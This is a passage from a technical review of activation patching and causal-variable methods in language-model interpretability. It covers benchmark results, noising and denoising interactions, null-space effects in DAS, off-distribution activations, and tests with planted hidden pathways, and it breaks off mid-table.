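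Suppose we patch each of ten plural donors into each of ten singular targets, and 90 of the 100 patches produce the predicted "are". The 90% score doesn't show whether the intervention is ambiguous or the hypothesis is wrong for some sentences. The ten failures might all involve the same donor, which fails on every target while the other nine succeed. Every target then has conflicting realisations, so "set the subject to plural" is ambiguous. The failures might also all involve the same target, on which every donor fails. The realisations then agree on each prompt and the effect is determinate, but the hypothesis is wrong about one kind of sentence. A method that has located the variable badly would cause additional failures.

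To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs results for several donors on the same target, which published scores rarely include. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that interventional tests of neural networks generally measure agreement averaged over interventions. It proposes looking instead for the smallest intervention on which two hypotheses disagree.

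*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) identifies the inputs on which a hypothesis works, instead of giving the hypothesis a single score. It calls two inputs interchange-consistent if patching between them gives the predicted result for every variable in the hypothesis, and it searches for sets of inputs on which the hypothesis holds completely. Every patch within such a set gives the predicted output, so donors from the set can't conflict on targets from the set. The inputs outside the set are the ones to examine for conflicts.

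### Current benchmark scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods for locating causal variables on the same models, prompts and donors. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition based on it. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer:

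| Variable | Whole activation | DAS | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Country of a city | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| Language of a city | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| Carrying a one in two-digit addition | 45% | 65% | 65% |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Letter of the right answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The measured effect depends a good deal on the layer. For the position of the correct answer, DAS scores 91% at its best layer but 77% on average across layers.

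The two multiple-choice variables show why the choice between patching a whole activation and patching a subspace matters. Suppose the target question labels its options A to D, and the donor question labels them W to Z and has X as its right answer. The model should answer "B", the target's second option, if a patch sets only the position, and "X" if it sets the letter. Patching the whole activation copies whatever information it contains about both position and letter. The same low-level change therefore counts as a realisation of two high-level interventions with different predicted effects, and it can't produce both.

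The mix of donors also affects the score. In the addition task, patching the carry from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25" should change the answer from 42 to 32. With randomly chosen donors, both sums have the same carry about half the time and the answer should not change, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50%. Mueller and colleagues therefore made half the test set from donors that always require a change, on which that patch would score zero.

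For a city's country, even the best entry fails on about one patch in five. The published averages don't show whether some donors fail where others succeed on the same prompt. For addition, though, a wrong hypothesis is a likely explanation for the low score, because removing the dimensions that seemed to hold the carry barely affected Llama's accuracy in the experiment described earlier.

Higher scores also need careful interpretation, because the winning entries add non-linear functions to DAS during training, and Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't contain. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't train its features on a high-level hypothesis. On the benchmark's city and multiple-choice variables, it is often competitive with methods that do.

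### Noise, swapped words and averages

Researchers knew before 2025 that the way they corrupted a prompt could change their conclusions. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the first adds random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", and the second replaces those words with "The Colosseum". Researchers then copy an activation from the original run into the corrupted run and measure how far the prediction "Paris" recovers. Both methods restore the same activation but leave the rest of the model in different states.

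The results for GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, which suggested that the MLPs there were important for recalling facts. The peak was hardly visible with replaced words. Across several variants of the experiment, it was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model, word replacement gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task used in many later experiments. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived at the park, Tom handed a ball to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced the heads involved. Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads make the Name Movers pay less attention to the repeated name. Other heads detect that a name occurs twice. One of these, head 10 in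 layer 0, helps on ordinary prompts, but its effect was negative on all three measures when Zhang and Nanda added noise, though less so on the logit difference. Its effect was not negative when they replaced words instead. They suspect that noise pushes the early layers into states that ordinary text would not produce, and they recommend replacing words.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this sensitivity more systematically in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computing exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 small. Across pairs of target and donor prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. Both prompts changed from pair to pair, so this variation combines conflicting effects from different donors with ordinary differences between targets, in unknown proportions.

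They also compared circuits, the sets of connections that a search algorithm identifies as important for a task. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they changed only whether the patched value came from a counterfactual prompt or from an average. This made almost no difference on subject-verb agreement, where 24 out of 25 connections were the same. On a task that requires naming a year later than a given one, averages produced a circuit of 28 connections, while counterfactual prompts produced a circuit containing only 16 of those 28.

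A different circuit doesn't always mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. When the researchers trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, the same procedure detected the difference.

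Disagreement between lists of important components is weaker evidence of ambiguity than disagreement between outputs. When connections can substitute for each other, a small change in the data can alter which ones a search algorithm selects without changing what the model does.

### Interactions that grow with distance

Even with a fixed pair of prompts and a fixed head, one can patch in two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces the head's output with its value on the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores the clean value. Researchers use both to measure how much a head matters. Write $Y(p, q)$ for the logit difference when the rest of the model receives prompt $p$ and the head's output comes from prompt $q$. With $c$ for the clean prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one,

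$$\text{noising} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k)$$

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study the gap between them, which they call the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k) - Y(k,c) + Y(k,k)$$

The interaction is zero if the head's contribution adds to the other components' contributions. Otherwise, its contribution depends on what the other components are doing. For one Name Mover in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, the denoising effect was 2.58 and the interaction was −2.28, so the noising effect was 0.29. This head ranks first of the model's 144 heads by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect.

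The size of the interaction has an upper limit:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot \kappa$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the distance between the head's two outputs, $\delta_B$ is the corresponding distance for the information that bypasses the head, and $\kappa$ is the maximum curvature of the later computation between those states. If the later layers are linear over that range, the curvature and the interaction are both zero. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved a head's output from its clean value to its corrupted one, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The direction of patching therefore tends to matter less when the prompts are similar.

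They measured this by ranking all the heads with each method and correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Task and change to the prompt | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one noun changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Later year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, no repeated name | 0.509 |

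In larger models, the correlations on the last two tasks were even lower, down to 0.10. The agreement result is reassuring for that task, but it comes from minimal pairs, so it doesn't cover donors such as "The authors near the senators", which differ from the target in much more than number.

The two versions of the indirect object task also lead to different conclusions about individual heads. Head 5 in layer 5, which helps to detect repeated names, ranks second under noising when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, but falls out of the top 26 when the names are swapped. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so a head that detects repetition does much the same thing in both runs. "Corrupt the names" could mean either changing which name is repeated or removing the repetition, and in this case specifying which one resolves the ambiguity.

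Noising and denoising set the head to different values in different contexts, so their results can differ without strictly conflicting. The difference becomes a problem when a researcher reports a head's effect as one number and then uses that number in another context.

### When later components recompute

Suppose that patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally can't determine whether the same patch would have the same effect after a change to an earlier head.

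Consider two heads, A and a later head B, and describe each output by a single number, $a$ or $b$. Both numbers are 0 in the clean run. When A changes, B recomputes to $b = 0.5a$. This is an example of an affine connection, one whose graph is a straight line. Now compare two possible rules for how the logit difference depends on the heads:

$$Y_{\text{additive}} = a + 2b, \qquad Y_{\text{interacting}} = a + 2b + 0.5\,a\,(b - 0.5a)$$

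| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | Additive rule | Interacting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B only | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

The rules give the same result whenever a researcher patches only one head. If they patch only B, the extra term is zero because $a$ is 0. If they patch only A, the term is zero because B recomputes to exactly $0.5a$. This holds for any donor and any strength, so more single-head patches would never distinguish the rules. To distinguish them, a researcher can patch both heads or hold B fixed while patching A.

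For a general affine connection $b = ma + c$, with A's clean value at $a_0$, the hidden term is any multiple of

$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The problem grows with the number of sites. With two sites, a cubic polynomial with one variable per site has 10 coefficients. Single-site patches on affine connections can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and the patches can determine only 16 independent combinations, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

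Transformers also contain non-affine connections. For the idealised cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, a connection through a normalisation step can hide only polynomials of degree five or higher, and one through a softmax (the function that sets attention weights) can't completely hide any polynomial. They therefore examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run patched two attention-layer outputs, first separately and then together, with 32 donors and seven strengths from −0.5 to 1.5.

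Every cubic interaction was at least partly visible to single-site patches in all 185 runs. But in 171 of them, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large, in mean square, on the states that joint patches reached as on the states that single-site patches reached. A researcher who patched one site at a time would have had much weaker evidence about it. This result concerns what an experiment could detect, and it doesn't show that the models contain such interactions.

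The same runs show that using different patching strengths for joint and single-site patches can create a false result. When joint patches used only ordinary donor values and single-site patches also used values beyond them, 105 runs seemed to contain something that joint patching tested less well than single-site patching. When both used the same set of strengths, the number fell to 9.

#### The four-point transport contrast

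To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues run the two interventions that ordinary patching leaves out. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when a researcher sets A's output to $u$ and B's to $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. The four-point transport contrast is

$$T_C(u, v) = \underbrace{\big[Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)\big]}_{\text{B's effect after A has changed}} - \underbrace{\big[Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)\big]}_{\text{B's effect when A is clean}}$$

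In the table, B's effect under the additive rule is 6 whether A is clean or changed, so the difference is (8 − 2) − (6 − 0) = 0. Under the interacting rule, B's effect rises from 6 when A is clean to 9 after A has changed, so the difference is (10 − 1) − (6 − 0) = 3.

Kadu and colleagues then applied the test to S-Inhibition heads (as A) and Name Movers (as B) in GPT-2 small. They analysed 31 runs, each with 256 combinations of outputs. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head changed the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, as a root mean square over the combinations. The largest deviation within each run had a median of 17.4% across runs. For these heads, an effect measured on its own usually carries over well, but the errors can be larger for individual combinations.

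One could not have learned this from single-site patches. A cubic model fitted to them predicted the contrast with a median error of 7.45 logits, while assuming that the contrast was zero gave an error of 0.01.

In a replication on 24 new prompts, the contrast stayed within both preregistered limits in all eight sentence templates. One limit was 0.10 logits, more than ten times the median contrast in the original runs, so meeting it is weak evidence that the contrast is small. The other was 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the original runs, so this limit allows a change of roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

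The replication was also meant to compare the S-Inhibition heads with early heads that have no known role in the task, but that comparison remained unresolved. The contrast was clearly above numerical noise in all 281 runs with S-Inhibition heads but in only 111 of 268 control runs. The control heads are also in layers 0 to 3, while the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so depth could explain a difference. Because the registered plan required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

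The small contrast is compatible with the large interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a Name Mover. They changed the prompt for the rest of the model, while Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head and fixed the Name Mover's output. Fixing that output also leaves out the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to act, by changing what the Name Movers copy. The test shows only that the two outputs combine almost additively once both are set.

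### Redundant causes

A patch with no effect can be as misleading as one whose effect depends on context. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if only Suzy's throw or only Billy's is removed, so someone who tested the throws by removing one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

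Two heads could be redundant in the same way. Suppose each writes "plural" to the final token, and a later component responds fully as soon as one of them does. If both heads start out plural, changing one to singular has no effect, but if both start out singular, changing one to plural switches the verb. The measured effect of a single head is therefore either full or zero, depending on the direction of the patch. For this reason, Mueller recommends both removing a component's signal where it is present and adding it where it is absent, which extends earlier advice from Heimersheim and Nanda.

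Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this exact kind of redundancy in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each remains detectable. The evidence was better for backups, which take over when another component fails. In the rock example, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's is the backup that would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Removing Billy's throw has no effect unless one also removes Suzy's.

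Later measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much this can matter. When they patched out the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another backup head went from hurting the model (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers had almost the same effect with or without the patch, so the label "backup" doesn't reliably predict that a head's effect will change.

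The effect of a whole group of heads can also change sign. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference in the intact model, but once the circuit is patched, they shift the output towards the wrong name.

A researcher could in principle patch every combination of heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million combinations. Mueller suggests searching step by step instead, and using more varied data and types of intervention. A model may store a variable such as grammatical number in more than one place. Patching one of those places could then leave the verb unchanged, while patching all of them would switch it, yet a researcher might describe either patch as setting the subject to plural.

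## Patches that give the expected answer through an unused pathway

A patch can change the output through a part of the model that ordinary inputs never use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(x, y)$. Every input sets $x$ to 1 or −1 and leaves $y$ at 0, and the rest of the model depends only on $y$. Since only $x$ varies between inputs, this activation doesn't contribute to differences in the output.

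A researcher who doesn't know this might choose as the coarse variable the projection onto the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$\tau(x, y) = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt{2}}$$

It separates the two kinds of input perfectly, since it is 0.71 when $x$ is 1 and −0.71 when $x$ is −1. The researcher now takes a target with the activation (−1, 0) and a donor with (1, 0), and sets the coarse variable to the donor's value in two ways:

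| What the researcher replaces | Activation | Coarse variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −0.71 | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Only the projection | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 |

In the last row, the projection has to rise by $\sqrt{2}$, and moving that far along the diagonal adds 1 to both numbers. Both patches give the coarse variable the same value, but only one changes the output, so this case has the same structure as the cholesterol example.

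Patching along the diagonal turns a difference in $x$, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in $y$, which does. Patching along either axis alone leaves the output unchanged. For a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the $x$ axis, the patched activation is $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, so the output is largest at 45 degrees. A method like DAS, which searches for the direction with the greatest effect, would pick the diagonal. The result would also look convincing, because swapping donor and target gives an output of −1.

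### An MLP layer in GPT-2 small

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case in a real model. It calls a direction like $x$ causally disconnected because setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. It calls a direction like $y$ dormant because patching it with values from ordinary inputs has almost no effect, although other values can have a large one.

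Makelov and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the S-Inhibition heads signal to the later Name Movers whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this signal at the final token. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP.

An MLP's hidden units affect the rest of the model only through an output matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the hidden values along any direction in the null space has no effect on anything later in the model. Makelov and colleagues split the DAS direction into a part inside the null space and a part outside it, then patched only the part outside. For the residual stream, they made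 a similar split using the matrices through which the Name Movers read the signal.

| What the researcher replaces | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it outside the null space | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
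| The part of it outside the null space | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The drop is a percentage of the unpatched logit difference between the two names, which averages about 3.3. A drop above 100% means that, after patching, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

Replacing all the hidden units also replaces the component along the DAS direction. The patches in the first two rows therefore set that component to the same value, but one makes the model slightly more confident in the right name and the other makes it much less confident. The two realisations thus conflict in a real model, although the conflict is in how strongly the model prefers the right name. The answer rarely changed with either patch.

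Most of the DAS direction's effect in the MLP disappears without the null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. This is what we would expect if the direction worked like the diagonal in the two-number example. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because no earlier component can send a signal around it. They also replaced the MLP's learned weights with random matrices and could still find a direction among the hidden units, with an even stronger effect.

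In a second experiment, they trained one DAS direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. Patching along these directions often produced the intended answer. The effect vanished when they removed the null-space part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

They prove that each such patch has the same effect at the patched token as a small edit to the MLP's output matrix. This could explain the earlier puzzle of why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

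Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common, though their argument is informal. It applies whenever two components communicate through the residual stream past an MLP that has no role in the task. The MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden units vary with the signal even if nothing uses that variation. Its output matrix can write in almost any direction, so some combination of hidden units would reproduce the signal. Adding the direction of that combination to the direction in which the hidden units already vary gives the diagonal.

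### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry is common, but consider it an ordinary fact about distributed representations, which interpretability methods ought to be able to discover. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both papers.

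Wu and colleagues argue that the null-space test can reject a direction that the network uses. Their example is a toy network with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, so that the output equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from a donor with $x = 5$ into a target with $x = 1$ correctly gives 5. But the part of this direction outside the null space is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

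This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length one, the patch gives 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but they state that this would make the loss larger. The rescaled test isn't informative in this network either, because the diagonal of the first two units also passes. The output is a single number, so only one direction lies outside the null space, and patching it always gives the donor's answer. GPT-2 small's MLP outputs 768 numbers, so a direction can fail the test there.

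Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. GPT-2 small solves 91.6% of the prompts, but patching along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they treat as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the fractional drop in logit difference can exaggerate small changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same.

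In their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Training may therefore have produced a direction that only returns the donor's answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work on other facts.

These experiments show that two patches can set the same component of a real activation to the same value and have opposite effects on the logit difference. This makes the manipulation ambiguous, whether or not one calls the result an illusion. The experiments don't show that the problem has misled careful users of DAS, because a researcher who reported accuracy on new examples would probably have discarded both kinds of direction.

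### Activations outside the natural distribution

The model in the two-number example never produces the activation (0, 1) on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that interventions often create such activations. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, taking the first coordinate from a point at the right edge and the second from a point at the top edge gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% beyond the edge. The paper proves that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. DAS rotates the axes before patching, so the box would have to line up with the rotated axes.

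They also measured the problem in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One method added the mean difference between two groups of activations, another replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a third used a version of DAS. With all three, the resulting activations differed from natural activations more than natural activations differed from one another.

Leaving the natural distribution is sometimes harmless. If $v$ lies in the null space of the next matrix $W$, then

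$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the later computation can't be affected by $v$. Similarly, if the model uses only the sign of a variable, a patch can give that variable an unusual size without changing the behaviour. Grant and colleagues stress that harm depends on the claim. A change that cancels out in the layer's output could still mislead someone studying a single neuron's contribution.

Their main example of a harmful case uses activations with four numbers and a next layer with three units. Each unit outputs zero if its input is negative:

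$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural activations. The researcher subtracts the mean activation for B from the mean for A, which gives the vector $d = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adds $d$ to each B activation.

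| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B plus $d$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus $d$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The vector changes the answer to A on both inputs. On the first input, it works through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. On the second, it works through $u_1$, which natural A activations also use. Judged only by the answers, the two interventions would look equally successful.

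Grant and colleagues suggest checking such results by moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations. This changes the first answer back to B, which they take to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural distribution. But it also changes the second answer back to B, although that patch used an ordinary unit. Both patched activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations. All three units are zero there, and the network doesn't classify the point as A.

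A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. With the first patched activation, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, the network never answers C when the signal is below 1. Two realisations can therefore give the same answers on every prompt a researcher tries but different answers on others.

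Each part of an activation can have an ordinary value even when the combination is unnatural. In another of their examples, the answer depends on the sign of

$$s = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on natural inputs, so these two numbers cancel. The target is (1, 1, 1, 1), with $s = 1$, and the donor is (3, 3, −1, −1), with $s = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the donor gives $s = -1$, which looks like a success. Copying only $h_1$ gives $s = 3$, a change in the opposite direction. Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practice.

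### A penalty for unnatural activations

Grant and colleagues' proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they collect natural activations in which the high-level variables already have the values that the patch should produce. The average of these, $h_{\text{CL}}$, serves as a target for the patched activation $\hat h$:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

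With the counterfactual latent (CL) penalty, DAS minimises $L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon L_{\text{CL}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the patched activations closer to the natural distribution without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

They also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces of the high-level variables. In a small artificial network, training on this penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes outside the training set.

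The two-number example shows why such a penalty may not be enough. The natural target there is (1, 0), so the penalty for a direction at angle $\theta$ is $1 - 1.5\cos 2\theta$. Maximising the output minus this penalty, with $\epsilon = 1$, gives an angle of about 17 degrees instead of 45. The patched activation is then (0.83, 0.55) and the output is 0.55. The true effect of $x$ is zero, so the patch still produces a false effect, though a smaller one. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways, and they had no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

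*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models (models trained to score other models' answers), uses distance for this purpose. It flags patched activations that are far from the natural distribution, then labels them harmless if they have little effect on the score and pernicious if they have a large effect. This rule helps only if distance is a good sign that a patch used the wrong pathway.

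### Planting pathways in real models

Testing whether distance is a good sign requires patches whose mechanism is already known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, obtained them by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied in model, task, site, pathway type and other factors.

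Their main tasks were subject-verb agreement and pronoun choice. In the pronoun task, "The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he", and a similar prompt about a queen by "she". All the interventions changed the residual stream at either the subject token or the final token.

Each planted unit reads the input of an MLP in a later layer:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde x - b), \qquad b = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} (u \cdot \tilde x) + \delta$$

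Here $\tilde x$ is the MLP's input at the final token, $u$ is a fixed direction, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test prompts and $\delta$ is a small margin. The threshold $b$ is higher than any value an ordinary test prompt produces, so the unit stays off and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that moves the activations in later layers far enough along $u$ switches the unit on.

Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. For half of them, $u$ was a direction along which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch could reach the threshold by overshooting. The other half used directions along which natural activations hardly vary. There were four types of pathway:

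| Type | How it affects the answer | Does any single unit look unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Through new units that are normally off | Yes |
| Hijack | Through one existing neuron | Yes |
| Distributed | Through 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | Through 128 existing neurons, each limited to its natural range | No |

As in the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, only the combination of neurons is unnatural in the in-range type.

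Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successes depended on the pathways. They call a patch a wrong-mechanism success if it gives the expected answer but the answer flips back when the planted units are off. They also use a broader label, pathway-dominated, for cases where the planted units supply more than half of the logit difference.

### A test in the later layers

In an ordinary model, a researcher can't switch off a hidden pathway without knowing where it is. Liu and Chen therefore developed a test called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which needs only the model and some ordinary prompts:

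1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Apply the patch and record the logit difference.
3. Apply the patch again, but force every MLP neuron after the site to stay within its normal range for the answer that the patch produced. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers respond to the corrected values.
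4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears.

The score compares this loss with a typical logit difference on ordinary prompts:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\, |\text{LD}(x)|}$$

Suppose a typical logit difference is 4 and a patch makes the model prefer "are" by 3. If clamping the neurons makes the model prefer "is" by 1, the loss is 4 and the score is 1. If clamping changes nothing, the score is 0. A change within the null space never reaches the later neurons, so it also scores 0.

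Another version of the test first moves each layer's activity onto a flat surface fitted to the 30 most similar natural activations. This can detect an unusual combination of neuron values even if each value is within its normal range.

### Why distance at the site fails

Liu and Chen compared these scores using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of averages across the four models. "Visible" covers the three types of pathway in which single units look unusual.

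| Score | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC, neurons kept in range | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC, with natural combinations | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

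On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, with values from 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and types of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes were closer to the natural distribution. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change at the site can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

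Distance did better when Liu and Chen also included unsuccessful patches and asked which patches were pathway-dominated, with values from 0.53 to 0.84, but researchers base their claims on the successful ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, was better than guessing in some cases and worse in others. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust the rule in *reward-lens*, although Liu and Chen didn't test reward models.

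HPC did well on visible pathways, as expected, because it flags neurons outside their normal range. The silent type is especially easy to detect because clamping a silent unit has almost the same effect as switching it off. The in-range cases are a fairer test, and results on them were uneven. The version with natural combinations scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the two Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.57 on pronouns in GPT-2 small and 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

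Individual results could also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and one detector's AUROC fell by 0.21. They therefore report only averages over many configurations.

### How DAS uses the planted pathways

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, it often found directions that worked mainly through them. These are the shares of its successes that were pathway-dominated:

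| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
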